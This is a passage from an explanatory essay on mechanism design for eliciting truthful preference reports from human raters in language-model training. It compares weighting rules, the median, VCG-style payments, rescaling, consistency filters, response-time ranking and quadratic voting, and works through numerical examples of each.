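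Other rules that favor accurate raters can encourage exaggeration. In one example from Hao and Duan's 2026 extension, a worker gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker whose belief is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 80% or more. Hao and Duan also prove that Hedge, a standard online-learning method whose weights shrink exponentially with squared error, isn't truthful. At a learning rate of 1, the best report for a 60% belief is about 68%, but at 0.1 it is about 60.5% (own arithmetic).

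The mechanism needs a correct answer that becomes available later. In the 2026 paper, the platform checks workers' traffic reports against delayed data from road sensors. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack this kind of verification. Occasional errors in the recorded outcome do little harm, because if it is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, the best report differs from the true belief by at most ε. For example, when one outcome in ten is wrong, a worker with a 60% belief does best to report 58% (own arithmetic).

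No later fact would settle whether a terse answer is better than a chatty one. A developer could use another rater's choice as the "correct" answer, but raters would then do best by predicting that choice. If other raters choose A 60% of the time, even someone who strongly prefers B should report 60% for A.

Finding the best judge may also be the wrong goal when people's tastes differ. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. That is good for traffic reports, but it would leave nearly everyone without a say on tone or style.

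Hao and Duan also assume that workers care only about their total weight over time. A worker who cares about the final model could report honestly for many rounds to build influence, then exaggerate in the last round, when there is no future weight to lose.

In the 2026 tests, GPT-2 learned to judge whether a radio channel was busy, and training with this mechanism worked better than training with any of the alternatives. Those tests support using the mechanism for questions with checkable answers.

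### Why the two papers disagree about the median

Hao and Duan (2024) call the median untruthful, while Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their version of it is nearly truthful. The papers make different assumptions about what raters want.

In Hao and Duan's model, raters want the system to select their own report. If the reports are 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7, the rater at 0.6 would not be selected by reporting honestly, but could share the median position by reporting 0.45. Hao and Duan conclude that everyone converges on a common number, which may not be anyone's real preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that raters care about how the final model behaves. Copying the median report gains these raters nothing, because it leaves the median unchanged.

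Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption is more relevant to a rater who exaggerates to change the language model. Hao and Duan's assumption fits someone who benefits from having influence, for instance through higher pay.

The 2026 extension instead criticizes the median for following the majority when one worker is always right and most of the others are wrong, even if everyone is honest. Its analysis no longer depends on workers misreporting under the median, although its conclusion still lists the method as untruthful. In the paper's language-model tests, the median did best among the alternatives to Hao and Duan's own mechanism.

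### Charging raters for their effect on others

Park and colleagues propose payments modeled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Raters state probabilities, and the developer chooses the aggregate with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each rater pays the total distance between the aggregate and everyone else's reports, minus the smallest that total could have been without that rater.

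The example with five raters shows why exaggeration no longer benefits a rater. If the developer measures distance by squaring the difference in percentage points, the best aggregate is the mean. The table shows the outcome for the rater with a 60% preference (own arithmetic).

| Report | Aggregate | Loss from distance | Charge | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 49% | 121 | 30 | 151 |
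| 80% | 53% | 49 | 182 | 231 |
| 100% | 57% | 9 | 462 | 471 |

Reporting 100% brings the aggregate closer to the rater's own opinion and reduces their loss by 112, but it raises their charge by 432. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best under such charges, whatever the other raters report.

The proof assumes that raters want the aggregate to match their own opinion and that they value the gap between the two in the same units as money. A rater may prefer A only slightly but still want the model to produce it every time, which makes their ideal 100%. Their total cost would be 2,631 if they reported 60% and 2,311 if they reported 100%, so they would report 100% even though the charge is larger (own arithmetic). The payments lead the rater to report the outcome they want, even when it exaggerates how strongly they prefer A.

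Raters can also cooperate to gain from exaggerating despite the charges. If the raters at 60% and 70% each add ten points to their reports, the first rater's total cost falls from 151 to 121 and the second's from 551 to 471 (own arithmetic).

Even when everyone is honest, raters with unusual opinions pay the most. The rater at 70% pays 110, while the rater at 45% pays 4. People with minority tastes might therefore decide not to take part. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could deduct them from raters' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical, which is one reason they designed a method without payments.

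### Two uses of a rater's scale

Since multiplying all of a rater's rewards by ten makes their choices almost deterministic, a developer might try to estimate each rater's scale and correct for it. This can remove the gain or increase it, depending on how the developer uses the estimate.

The developer can give every rater the same range by fitting a separate reward function for each rater, rescaling it so that the rater's best response scores 1 and worst scores 0, and adding up the results. Rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 and rewards of 8, 4 and 0 both become 1, 0.5 and 0, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating the overall scale.

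Economists call a rule scale independent if rescaling one person's rewards leaves the choice unchanged. Park and colleagues attribute this property to a rule by Zhong and colleagues. One way to achieve it is to multiply raters' rewards instead of adding them. Suppose one rater gives A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3 (own arithmetic). B wins by sum, 4 to 3, and by product, 3 to 2. If the first rater multiplies both rewards by ten, A wins by sum, 21 to 13, but B still wins by product, 30 to 20. However, the product depends on where each rater's zero is, and Bradley–Terry data determine only the differences between rewards.

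Rescaling all raters' rewards to the same range doesn't remove the gain from exaggerating some preferences more than others. A sincere rater's rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0 become 1, 0.875 and 0 after rescaling. If the same rater always chooses the favored response, the data contain only a ranking, and a fit with a small penalty on large rewards spaces the responses evenly, at 1, 0.5 and 0 after rescaling. The first response's lead over the second is then four times as large as with sincere choices (own arithmetic).

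The correction also removes real differences in how much people care. With only two responses, every rater gives their preferred response a 1 and the other a 0, so the method only counts how many people prefer each.

The other option is to give consistent raters more weight, treating consistency as a sign of reliability. This can reward exaggeration twice, because a deterministic rater chooses A more often and each of those choices counts for more. Suppose a developer weights raters by how often they repeat their answers, scaling linearly from zero for chance-level agreement to one for perfect agreement. A sincere rater with a 60% preference for A repeats an answer 52% of the time and gets a weight of 0.04, while a deterministic rater gets 1. The sincere rater's choices favor A by a net 0.2 per comparison, so the weighting raises the deterministic rater's influence from five times the sincere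 rater's to 125 times (own arithmetic).

Many crowdsourcing systems alternate between guessing the correct answers from workers' reports and updating their estimates of each worker's reliability based on how well that worker's reports match the guesses. Hao and Duan prove that this can reward a worker for always giving the majority's answer instead of choosing in proportion to their belief.

For example (own arithmetic), suppose five workers each start with an estimated reliability of 70% and four of them choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, their estimated reliability rises to about 73%. If they choose B, it falls to about 64%. A fifth worker who chooses A with 60% probability therefore averages about 69%. The incentive favors the popular response, so a worker who always chose an unpopular one would lose influence.

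*Users as Annotators* (2025) judges the quality of users' feedback without verified answers by showing them responses from two language models, one known to perform better. But a user who slightly prefers the better model and always chooses it would look more careful than one who chooses it 60% of the time, and a user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

Filtering annotators by consistency can change results substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removed answers may have been mostly noise, but such a filter also favors deterministic raters.

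### Separate signs of preference strength

Developers can infer preference strength from evidence other than how often raters choose a response. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank can use response times, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. It ranks each rater's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest. Training then favors rewards that score the chosen response higher in every comparison, with larger gaps in the faster ones.

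ResponseRank compares the speed of each answer only with others in the same group, so a rater who is quick at everything doesn't appear to have stronger preferences than a slower one. It can also use stated strength, but if a rater called every preference "clear", there would be nothing to rank. With one comparison per group, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and always choosing the favored response would still widen the reward gap.

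A rater who knows how the method works could fake the ranking by answering quickly on the pairs they care about and slowly on the others. Suppose two comparisons in a group each have a current reward gap of 0.41 in favor of the chosen response. Under the ordinary loss, each pushes its gap wider by 0.4. If the rater answers one faster, its push rises to 0.625 and the other's falls to 0.025 (own arithmetic). The rater can shift influence between comparisons this way but can't make every preference look stronger than the rest.

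Response times may also be a poor measure of preference strength. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. But response times performed poorly on MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot comparisons described earlier. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which probably obscured the link between speed and strength.

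Agreement between annotators worked much better, matching the Bradley–Terry model's benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs. No single rater controls that signal, but raters still inflate it by always choosing the response they favor. Four sincere raters who each choose A 60% of the time all make the same choice about 16% of the time (own arithmetic). If they always choose A instead, they agree every time, and their slight preference looks as strong as possible.

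### Limited budgets for intensity

A developer could also give raters a fixed number of points to divide among their comparisons, so that putting more points on one leaves fewer for the others. This prevents raters from exaggerating every preference at once, but they may still misreport which preferences are strongest.

Suppose three comparisons matter to a rater in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and each point has the same effect wherever the rater spends it (own arithmetic). The rater's best strategy is to spend every point on the first comparison, which hides the other two preferences. Quadratic voting avoids this by requiring points equal to the square of the influence. Three units of influence take nine points, two take four and one takes one. With 14 points, the rater does best to assign three, two and one units to the comparisons, in proportion to how much each matters to them.

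That result depends on influence being equally useful in every comparison. If the rater thinks the first comparison is nearly settled, so that influence there is half as useful, the best allocation is about 2.1, 2.8 and 1.4 units. The second preference then looks stronger than the first. To make this adjustment well, raters need to know others' choices, which they seldom do.

A rule that is strategyproof on a single question may also become manipulable when several answers must share a fixed total. LeGrand and Cytron note that this may happen to their approval-rating rule when a group divides a limited resource among several uses, because increasing one share must reduce another.

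If every rater gets the same number of points, one who cares deeply about many comparisons gets no more than one who barely cares about any. How a rater distributes the points can show which of their preferences are strongest, but not whether those preferences are stronger than another rater's.
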